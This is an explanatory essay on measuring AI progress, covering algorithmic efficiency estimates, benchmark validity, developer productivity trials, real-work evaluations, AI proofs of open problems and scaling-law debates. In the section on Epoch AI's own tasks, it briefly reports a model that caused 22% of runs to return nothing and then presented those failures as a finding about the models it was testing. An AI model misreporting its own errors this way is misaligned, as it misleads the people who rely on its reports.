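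### Rigour and trial and error

Two papers from 2018 had warned about such problems. In *Winner's Curse?*, D. Sculley and colleagues argued that researchers put too much emphasis on beating the previous best score and too little on finding out why a method worked. They called for researchers to tune baselines carefully, run ablations and report negative results. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that researchers presented speculation as explanation and credited new network designs with gains that came from tuning.

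The usual reply is that fast, loose trial and error has worked. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that it can work because developers can train a system directly on the measure they use to judge it, so performance can rise without a mature theory. Medical researchers cannot experiment so freely on patients. Rigour also takes a lot of computing power. Melis and colleagues' tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one small LSTM, and nobody could afford that many for a leading language model.

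Years of informal experiments with regularisers helped to bring the LSTM's perplexity down from 78.4 to 58.3. This progress was real, but researchers had credited much of the improvement to new designs that turned out to be no better. Trial and error is often enough for a company that only needs a better model, but it is a poor guide for researchers, who need to know which change made the difference when they decide which idea to develop next.

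### Computation needed for a fixed score

Another way to measure progress is to fix a score and measure how much computation a method needs to reach it. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a new method needs a quarter as much computation as an old one to reach one target score, and an even smaller fraction to reach a harder one. Its compute-equivalent gain is 4 at the first target and larger at the second.

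| Target error rate | Computation, old method | Computation, new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 units | 50 units | 2 |
| 20% | 1,000 units | 250 units | 4 |
| 10% | 10,000 units | 1,250 units | 8 |

Suppose one team used 100 units of computing power to reach an error rate of 30% with an old method. Years later, another team used 1,250 units to reach 10% with a new method. The old method would have needed 10,000 units to reach 10%, so the new method cut the computing power required by a factor of 8. The second team also used 12.5 times as much computing power as the first. Multiplied together, these two factors give the 100-fold increase that the old method would have needed to get from 30% to 10%. At an error rate of 30%, however, the new method would only have halved the computing power required.

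Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the computation needed to match AlexNet on ImageNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. They also cite a 2013 review by Grace of fields such as chess and Go, where gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu later estimated that the computation required for ImageNet halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

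The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024), which used 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the 2024 paper found that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of roughly 22,000 over about a decade.

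The estimate comes from comparing existing models, not from experiments. It assumes that every lab has equally good methods at any given time, which Epoch AI now calls "clearly false". Labs with more computing power may also have better methods, which makes their effects hard to separate. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

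### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain in experiments. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and reversed its improvements one at a time. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, predicted a 21.7-fold total, but together the changes gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Adding published estimates for untested changes, such as better data, raised the total to about 76-fold.

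They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's gain rose from 7.9 at an easy target to 29 at a harder one, similar to the pattern in the invented example. When they extended this trend to about 10²² operations, roughly what a notable model used in 2023, the total gain was 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it came from switching to Transformers and from better balancing model size with the amount of training text, two changes whose benefits grow with computing power.

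If this is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady supply of new ideas came from using a few ideas with more computation. Small developers would have gained far less. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law implies over ten years.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the method used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use the same efficient design, a mixture of experts. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

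This evidence is not strong enough to settle whether progress has favoured large scales, although *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers it conclusively shown. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and the trend extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments. Gundlach and colleagues based their LSTM on the tuned LSTMs of Melis and colleagues, but acknowledge that more tuning at each size might narrow the gap, so the LSTM could still be a weak baseline.

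*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for a similar effect in newer models by testing whether extra computation had become more effective since late 2022 at raising scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The estimates suggested that it had, but none was statistically significant. This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because both of the large changes they found came before most of that period.

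### Better models or better data

Better training text can also improve efficiency. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) separates the effect of text from that of model recipes by training small models on combinations of recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. Using both improved it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, well below the 44 expected if the separate gains multiplied.

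The test was a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, so part of the gain from data may come from preparing models for questions of that kind. One collection with plenty of code, patents and scientific papers produced worse results than an older one made of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han attribute this partly to the first collection's poor match with the test. They also point out that many recipe improvements matter mainly because they keep very large training runs stable, a benefit that hardly shows up in small models.

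| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet on ImageNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at the scale of notable models, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | Small-scale pretraining, 2019–2025 | 1.57 |
| Epoch AI | All training of recent models, including post-training | 10 |

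Epoch AI's figure is a best guess, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. It is the only one in the table meant to cover the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, so it may be the most relevant to current systems. But developers publish little data on this reinforcement learning, so the figure has the least direct evidence behind it. Patel and Han's figure comes from a controlled experiment, but it used models far smaller than any that companies sell.

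## Comparing scores with real work and unsolved problems

Someone choosing a model for a job needs to know whether a higher score means better results at work. Finding out requires measuring those results separately, which is a test of predictive validity. It has four steps:

1. Choose an outcome outside the benchmark, such as the share of a model's code changes that a software project would accept.
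2. Predict that outcome from the benchmark score.
3. Measure it, preferably with models and tasks that played no part in making the prediction.
4. Compare the size of the results as well as the order of the models, because a benchmark can get one right and the other wrong.

METR (2026) checked a prediction of this kind for SWE-bench Verified, which counts a bug fix as correct if it passes the tests. The people who maintain the software would not have merged roughly half of the passing fixes, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. So if a model scores 60%, a better prediction is that maintainers would accept its fixes for about 30% of real bugs. METR does not treat this as a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would.

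A benchmark can also predict performance on real work well across all models but poorly among the best ones. Similarly, height predicts basketball ability much better in the general population than within a professional team, where everyone is tall. Buyers usually choose between a few leading models with similar scores, where the prediction is weakest.

### What benchmarks leave out

Most benchmark questions state what the model should do, but clients often don't know what to ask. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. One agent correctly answered that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't warn her that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, so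 delaying the sale past then could be very expensive. A test that scored only the answer to Anna's question would have given the agent full marks.

Benchmark scores also miss parts of software work. A developer usually changes existing code, which has its own conventions, and someone else then reviews the change. A fix that passes every test may still be hard to read, or may duplicate something the project already has. Some errors at work also do far more harm than others, while benchmarks usually count every question the same.

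Many jobs have no suitable benchmark. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 public agent benchmarks that are not yet saturated with an official list of American occupations. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 work tasks, or about 5%. Only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five benchmark prompts. These include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor and Surge AI both sell data for training and testing models, so they benefit from demand for new benchmarks.

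### Developers with and without AI

The most direct way to measure a tool's usefulness is to let people use it for some of their work and see what changes. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, did this with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed tasks they already planned to do, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers recorded how long each task took.

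The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI. Beforehand, they predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. People's impressions of how much a tool helps them are therefore poor evidence that benchmark scores predict performance on real work.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

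| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The second trial suggests a speedup, but both of its confidence intervals include zero. METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made these problems worse.

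Holding back tasks where AI helps makes the measured saving too small. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer withholds three of the five tasks where AI helps, the measured saving falls to 14%. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

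The first result is good evidence about early-2025 tools used by experts on familiar code. It doesn't contradict the high benchmark scores of the time, which measured what a model could do alone. A model can solve a problem correctly and still slow down someone who could have solved it in less time than it takes to check the model's work. Neither trial provides much evidence about the models of late 2026.

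### Office tasks and freelance projects

GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, covers 44 occupations in the industries that contribute most to the American economy. A model receives a request and any reference files, and produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Experts from the same occupation then compare its work with a professional's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it reported that the model's work matched or beat the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons.

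The same model, GPT-5.2, did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects, including architecture, video and audio. The Decoder reports that the index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $600 each on average. Human evaluators judged that a client would accept GPT-5.2's work as at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5% of projects.

Both tests compare a model with a professional, so the large difference in scores comes mainly from the tasks. A GDPval request usually calls for one or two familiar kinds of file and supplies the context. A Remote Labor Index project may require a 3D model, several images made from it and a plan with correct measurements. One unusable part can make the whole project fail.

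The best score on the index then rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, had the top score, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) Better models explain only part of this gain, because the newer ones also had a stronger harness, in which a second agent criticised each piece of work and the first revised it. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because its prices were higher.

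The team also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. They adjusted it until it matched the human results for four earlier systems, then applied it to two newer models.

| Model | Pass rate, human evaluators | Pass rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems, combined | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but it overestimated the two new ones by a factor of two to three. One reason is that a good judge must use professional software. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed, which only someone who opened the 3D file would notice. A correction that works for last year's models can therefore fail on this year's, and the same could happen to the rule of halving SWE-bench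 scores. GDPval's automated grader has a milder version of this problem, since it agrees with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agree with each other.

Results on the Remote Labor Index also conflict with the assumption behind METR's time horizon that tasks are harder for AI if they take people longer. Success rates on the index stayed flat or rose slightly as the time people needed increased. Models took minutes to finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. A time horizon estimated from software tasks therefore can't predict which freelance projects a model will complete.

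### Changes that a maintainer would merge

Cognition, a coding company, designed FrontierCode to include the maintainer's judgement in the score. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models can already write correct code, so a benchmark should measure whether the code is good. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent in that version received a project and one open issue, and its change was checked with hidden tests and a marking guide written by a maintainer. The guide covered whether the change did what it should, broke nothing else, built cleanly and followed the project's conventions.

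Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026, again to measure whether a maintainer would merge a code change. That is a more demanding standard than passing tests, and probably a better guide to useful work. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published when it announced the model in November. The score is still a prediction of what maintainers would do. A marking guide can't list every reason for rejecting a change, and a maintainer may accept a flawed one after a short discussion. Cognition also sells coding agents, and Epoch AI's review of version 1.1 found too little information to judge the benchmark's quality.

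### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own work because it can judge that work better than most outsiders could. In October 2026, as Mantell and Stewart describe, it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee. Each model got one attempt per task, with no human help.

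*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Their work met 65% of the criteria for an employee's work, which does not mean they could take over 65% of the job. Their work on every task would have needed revision. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing, which would have misled an employee who relied on the report. However, Epoch AI had dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

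In November Hong repeated the exercise with newer models, and again none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

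The different strengths that Lee found behind similar overall scores can't fully explain the gap, because the models Lee compared, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, tied on Epoch AI's tasks in October. Chance may also play a part, so although the lead is probably real, its size is uncertain. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, its average over 11 tasks would have a 95% margin of error of about 15 points.

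A different set of tasks can even reverse the order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly in software engineering. Kan and colleagues criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, and prefer fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most. That makes sense for tracking leading models, but the results can't show how much of the economy's work AI can do.

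### Why the results differ

These studies give very different impressions of what AI can do at work, partly because they measure different things.

| Study | Newest models covered here | Who does the work | Tasks | How it is judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's two trials | 2025 | Experienced developers, with or without AI | Their own software projects | Time taken |
| GDPval | December 2025 | AI alone | Separate office tasks | Experts compare it with a professional's work |
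| Remote Labor Index | Mid-2026 | AI alone, with an AI critic | Whole freelance projects | People decide whether a client would accept it |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | November 2026 | AI alone | Changes to existing software | Standards of the project's maintainers |
| Epoch AI's tasks | November 2026 | AI alone | Work of a research organisation | Staff apply their standard for employees |

The date matters most for the METR trials, whose tools are now more than a year old. The amount of human help also matters, because a model that produces finished work 16% of the time may be useless to a client who wants to hand over a whole project but very useful to a freelancer who can fix the other 84%. None of the last four studies measures the benefit to the freelancer, and only METR's trials compare people with and without the tool.

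### Problems nobody had solved

All these tests use tasks that somebody has already done, so a model may have seen something similar in training. An unsolved problem has no known solution that could appear in the training data. Mathematics is the best source of such problems, and its ordinary tests are becoming too easy for models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

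On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz explains in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9%. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported. According to the Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check.

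A much more famous result came the next month, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Linford (2026) reports in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Few people could read that, but Alpöge also released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

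Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file, but people still have to confirm that this statement means what mathematicians intended. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement takes only a few lines and was already in Lean's standard library. It can be harder in mathematical physics, where experts may disagree about how to state a problem formally. For OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof, which concerns the mathematics behind particle physics, physicists appointed by the company affirmed the Lean version, according to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026).

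These results are strong evidence of generalisation to new problems, because nobody could have trained a model on a proof that didn't exist. The evidence is weaker for problems that are merely listed as open. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions that the list's owner didn't know about.

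Solutions to previously unsolved problems are weaker evidence about how models handle unfamiliar kinds of task. Developers know theorem proving well, and they can train models on enormous numbers of proofs because a program can check each one. The Riemann proof was a new and extraordinarily hard example of this familiar task. ARC-AGI-3 games are far easier for people, but a model has to work out for itself what the task is.

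The 9% also depends on which problems OpenAI chose, since a list with many neglected questions would give a higher figure than one with only famous ones. It counts "solutions or progress", which combines complete answers with partial ones, so it isn't the chance that the model would solve the next open problem someone gave it. For the Riemann hypothesis, there is only a single success, and we can't calculate a percentage without knowing how many other famous problems people tried with the same model and failed to solve.

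The amount of human guidance also differed. Alpöge steered the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore evidence of what a mathematician and a model can do together, while the manuscripts are better evidence of what a model can do mostly alone. Researchers could separate the effect of guidance from the model's own ability by giving a model the same problem with and without an expert's hints. They would have to do this before anyone published the solution, because a problem is no longer a clean test once its solution is public.

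The biggest limit is that few fields have an automatic checker like Lean. With a checker, a model can fail hundreds of times and still succeed, because it needs only one correct proof. At Epoch AI, models had one attempt, and a person had to read the result. This helps explain how AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same month that no model met the standard for an Epoch AI employee.

Laboratory experiments can check designs that nobody has made before, but each attempt takes time and materials. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that 35 of 322 proteins made from GPT-6.2 designs, or about 11%, attached to their intended targets. Attaching to a target doesn't make a protein a working medicine. For research design or tax advice, no experiment quickly separates good work from bad, so an expert has to judge each result.

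## Judging whether scaling leads to general intelligence

Models can now prove famous theorems but still do not work to the standard of an ordinary employee, so people cite recent results both for and against the idea that current methods will lead to general intelligence. Much of the disagreement is about scaling, which means improving a system with more parameters, data or computation while leaving its method largely unchanged. The strongest evidence for scaling is a formula that predicts how a language model's loss falls as these increase.

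### A formula for the loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

- L is the model's average loss in predicting the next token at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
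- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size. A sets how large it is, and α sets how fast it shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text, with B and β playing the same roles.

Chinchilla, the model built to test the paper's findings, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The paper's constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. These give a size term of 0.083 and a data term of 0.163, which are added to E for a predicted loss of 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the predicted loss falls to 1.81.

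The constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the training results from the colours of the points in a published chart and found that the formula fitted them poorly. Part of the error came from rounding β, which should have been 0.2849. The rest came from the fitting program, which stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them.

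| | Chinchilla, published constants | Ten times both | Chinchilla, corrected constants | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.038 | 0.081 | 0.037 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

Training takes roughly 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so increasing both tenfold takes about 100 times as much computation. The corrected formula predicts that this removes more than half of the avoidable loss but none of E, the irreducible loss. The model's uncertainty about the next token falls from the equivalent of an even choice among 7.2 tokens to an even choice among 6.6.

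The correction also matters for how developers use their computation. The published constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 is the best ratio only for minimising loss with a fixed amount of training computation. Many developers train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run.

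Other formulas may extrapolate better. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that had about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's error in one test far outside the fitted range. In another test, the two did about equally well. The loss predicted for a much larger model is therefore an estimate that depends on the choice of formula.

### Why a predictable loss does not predict abilities

Even an accurate formula for loss doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 1.89 will be able to do. Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about as much computation to train as Chinchilla. The corrected formula puts Gopher's loss at 2.00, only 0.03 above Chinchilla's. But Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

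Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

Their most instructive example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, and its makers suggested that its design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM did better than guessing at 540 billion parameters without a major change of design, so GPT-3 had failed because it was too small.

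Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument. To illustrate it, suppose a sum has a four-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p. It then gets the whole answer right with probability p⁴.

| Chance of each digit being right | Chance of the whole answer being right |
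|---|---|
| 30% | 1% |
| 60% | 13% |
| 90% | 66% |

Models get steadily better at producing correct digits, but their scores on a test that gives no partial credit stay near zero and then jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth, though they accepted that some jumps could be real.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in models whose scores were still close to chance. But they also found jumps on multiple-choice tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Learning the format explains some of these jumps, since MMLU scores rose much more gradually after practice with multiple-choice questions.

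The scoring argument is convincing about what happens inside the models, but sudden jumps still matter. One wrong digit makes an invoice wrong, so people who use a model may still see a sudden change. And a smooth curve drawn afterwards doesn't show in advance when a model will become useful.

Researchers have made some progress in forecasting what larger models will be able to do. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that abilities follow pretraining loss more closely than parameter count, and often appear once the loss falls below some threshold. It also reviews work that predicts the loss on one dataset from the loss on another, for models trained with up to about twenty times as much computation. Post-training makes such forecasts harder. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training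 can shift performance substantially, so models with similar pretraining budgets can differ widely.

### Four meanings of scaling

The Chinchilla formula covers only pretraining. People now also use "scaling" for more reinforcement learning, more test-time compute, and sometimes better tools and memory.

| What increases | Evidence that it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Loss falls predictably, and larger models passed tests that smaller ones failed | The supply of human text is finite |
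| Reinforcement learning | Reasoning models solve much harder problems in mathematics and programming | Developers need tasks whose results they can score |
| Test-time compute | o3 rose from 75.7% to 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 with 172 times as much | Each further gain becomes more expensive |
| Tools and memory | GPT-6 Astra rose from 62.7% to 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort when it kept its reasoning | Part of the ability may belong to the harness |

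Whether a claim about scaling is true can depend on which kind of scaling it refers to. Larger models without reasoning training made little progress on ARC-AGI-1, so people who doubted that pretraining alone would solve it were right. But some also concluded that companies building language models would continue to make little progress on it, and they were wrong because the companies added reinforcement learning and test-time compute.

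This addition could count as a new method, because it was new when developers introduced it, or as scaling, because they have been scaling it since. Anyone who claims that "scaling works" should therefore say whether they mean only a larger version of today's recipe or also anything the same companies may add to it.

### What the critics think is missing

Sutton (2019), a critic of language models, made the best-known argument for relying on computation in *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had ultimately been the most effective, by a large margin. For example, he credited Deep Blue's victory at chess to massive search rather than human understanding of the game. He wrote that researchers kept building their own knowledge into their systems because it helped in the short term.

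In September 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to imitate what people say instead of learning from the results of their own actions. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He said they made it possible to use enormous amounts of computation, but they depend on human text, which will eventually hold them back. He estimates that fluent language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence".

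Developers hope to make up for the shortage of text with synthetic data, which Sutton considers a big mistake. Khurram Javed, who co-founded the company Oak Lab with Sutton, gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Someone would have to understand the problem before they could generate suitable data, so human expertise would still be the bottleneck. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulation, and that an agent should do this itself.

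Sutton also said that no AI system yet learns a model of its world and then plans with it, and Javed added that at least none does so with concepts it discovered itself. The ARC-AGI-3 agents that plan using their own simulation of a game come close to a counterexample, but the games are tiny compared with the real world, and the agents' weights don't change while they play.

Ilya Sutskever, who helped to create AlexNet and GPT-3 and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks models' central weakness is generalisation. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thought another student, who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well, would probably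 have the better career. Sutskever suspects that companies make the problem worse by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to do well on.

One reply is that evolution prepared people to learn. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for. If people learn even these quickly and reliably, they probably have a better learning method, not just better built-in knowledge. The argument is reasonable, though general abilities that evolved for other purposes could also help with mathematics.

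Sutskever doubted that 100 times more scale would transform AI, and called for a return to research. He pointed out that AlexNet needed only two graphics processors, and the first Transformer no more than 64. But he doesn't reject scaling, and said that his company now had research worth scaling. 余's *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, reported that the company made a deal with Nvidia in July 2026 that should increase its computing power about tenfold. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that the company might soon show a product, but outsiders cannot judge the new method until they can test it.

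François Chollet objects that a model with enough training examples can score well without being capable of abstraction, the ability to build a new rule for a new situation. The ARC-AGI-3 results are some evidence against this description of current systems, at least in games with fixed rules.

Yann LeCun thinks systems need world models, which predict the consequences of actions. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds them. He has also argued that a model that writes one token at a time must eventually go wrong. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1%, this probability is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000.

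The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct them, but reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes. A proof as long as the one for the Riemann hypothesis would have been impossible if no mistake could be corrected. However, Lean could reject incorrect steps in that proof, so the proof is weaker evidence that models can do long work without a checker.

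The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has emphasised reliability. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that neural networks are best suited to jobs where rough answers are good enough, and that they should be combined with systems that follow explicit rules. Models have since improved at mathematics far more than the title suggests, but their most trustworthy results come with proofs that a rule-based program has checked, which supports his case for combining the two.

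### The case for current methods

Those who expect current methods to lead to general intelligence mostly argue from trends. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high school student, and attributes most of the difference to more computation and more efficient algorithms. If both kept improving at the same rate, a similar jump would follow by about 2027. In January 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI.

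The strongest support for this view is the number of apparent limits that have disappeared. A larger model was enough to overcome the one on Word in Context. Overcoming the one on ARC-AGI-1 took reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and the one on ARC-AGI-3 disappeared in about six months. There is good reason to expect that a new weakness seen in 2026 may not last either.

But the argument doesn't show that every weakness will disappear. Companies report the problems they solve, and tests with automatic scoring are the easiest to train for. The comparison with schoolchildren also hides how uneven models' abilities are, since no preschooler or high school student resembles a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but couldn't reliably judge which of its research findings matter.

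Not everyone at the laboratories thinks scaling is sufficient either. In December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that developers should push scaling as far as possible, but that AGI might also require one or two breakthroughs.

Researchers outside the leading companies have been more doubtful. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered the question, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey is good evidence of what many researchers believed at the time, but it predates most of the results from reasoning models and agents. Some respondents may also not have counted reinforcement learning and tools as "current approaches".

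### Predictions and the record

Forecasts with dates are easier to check than general statements about what AI can or cannot do.

| Who and when | Prediction | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, 2011 | Human-level AI around 2028 | Still open |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained only on text, however large, would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Wrong, since chatbots soon answered such questions correctly |
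| Gary Marcus, May 2022 | By 2029, AI will not manage three of five tasks, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning written proofs into checkable code | Still open, with far more progress on proofs than on cooking |
| Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably within two years | Wrong, since the best model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 |
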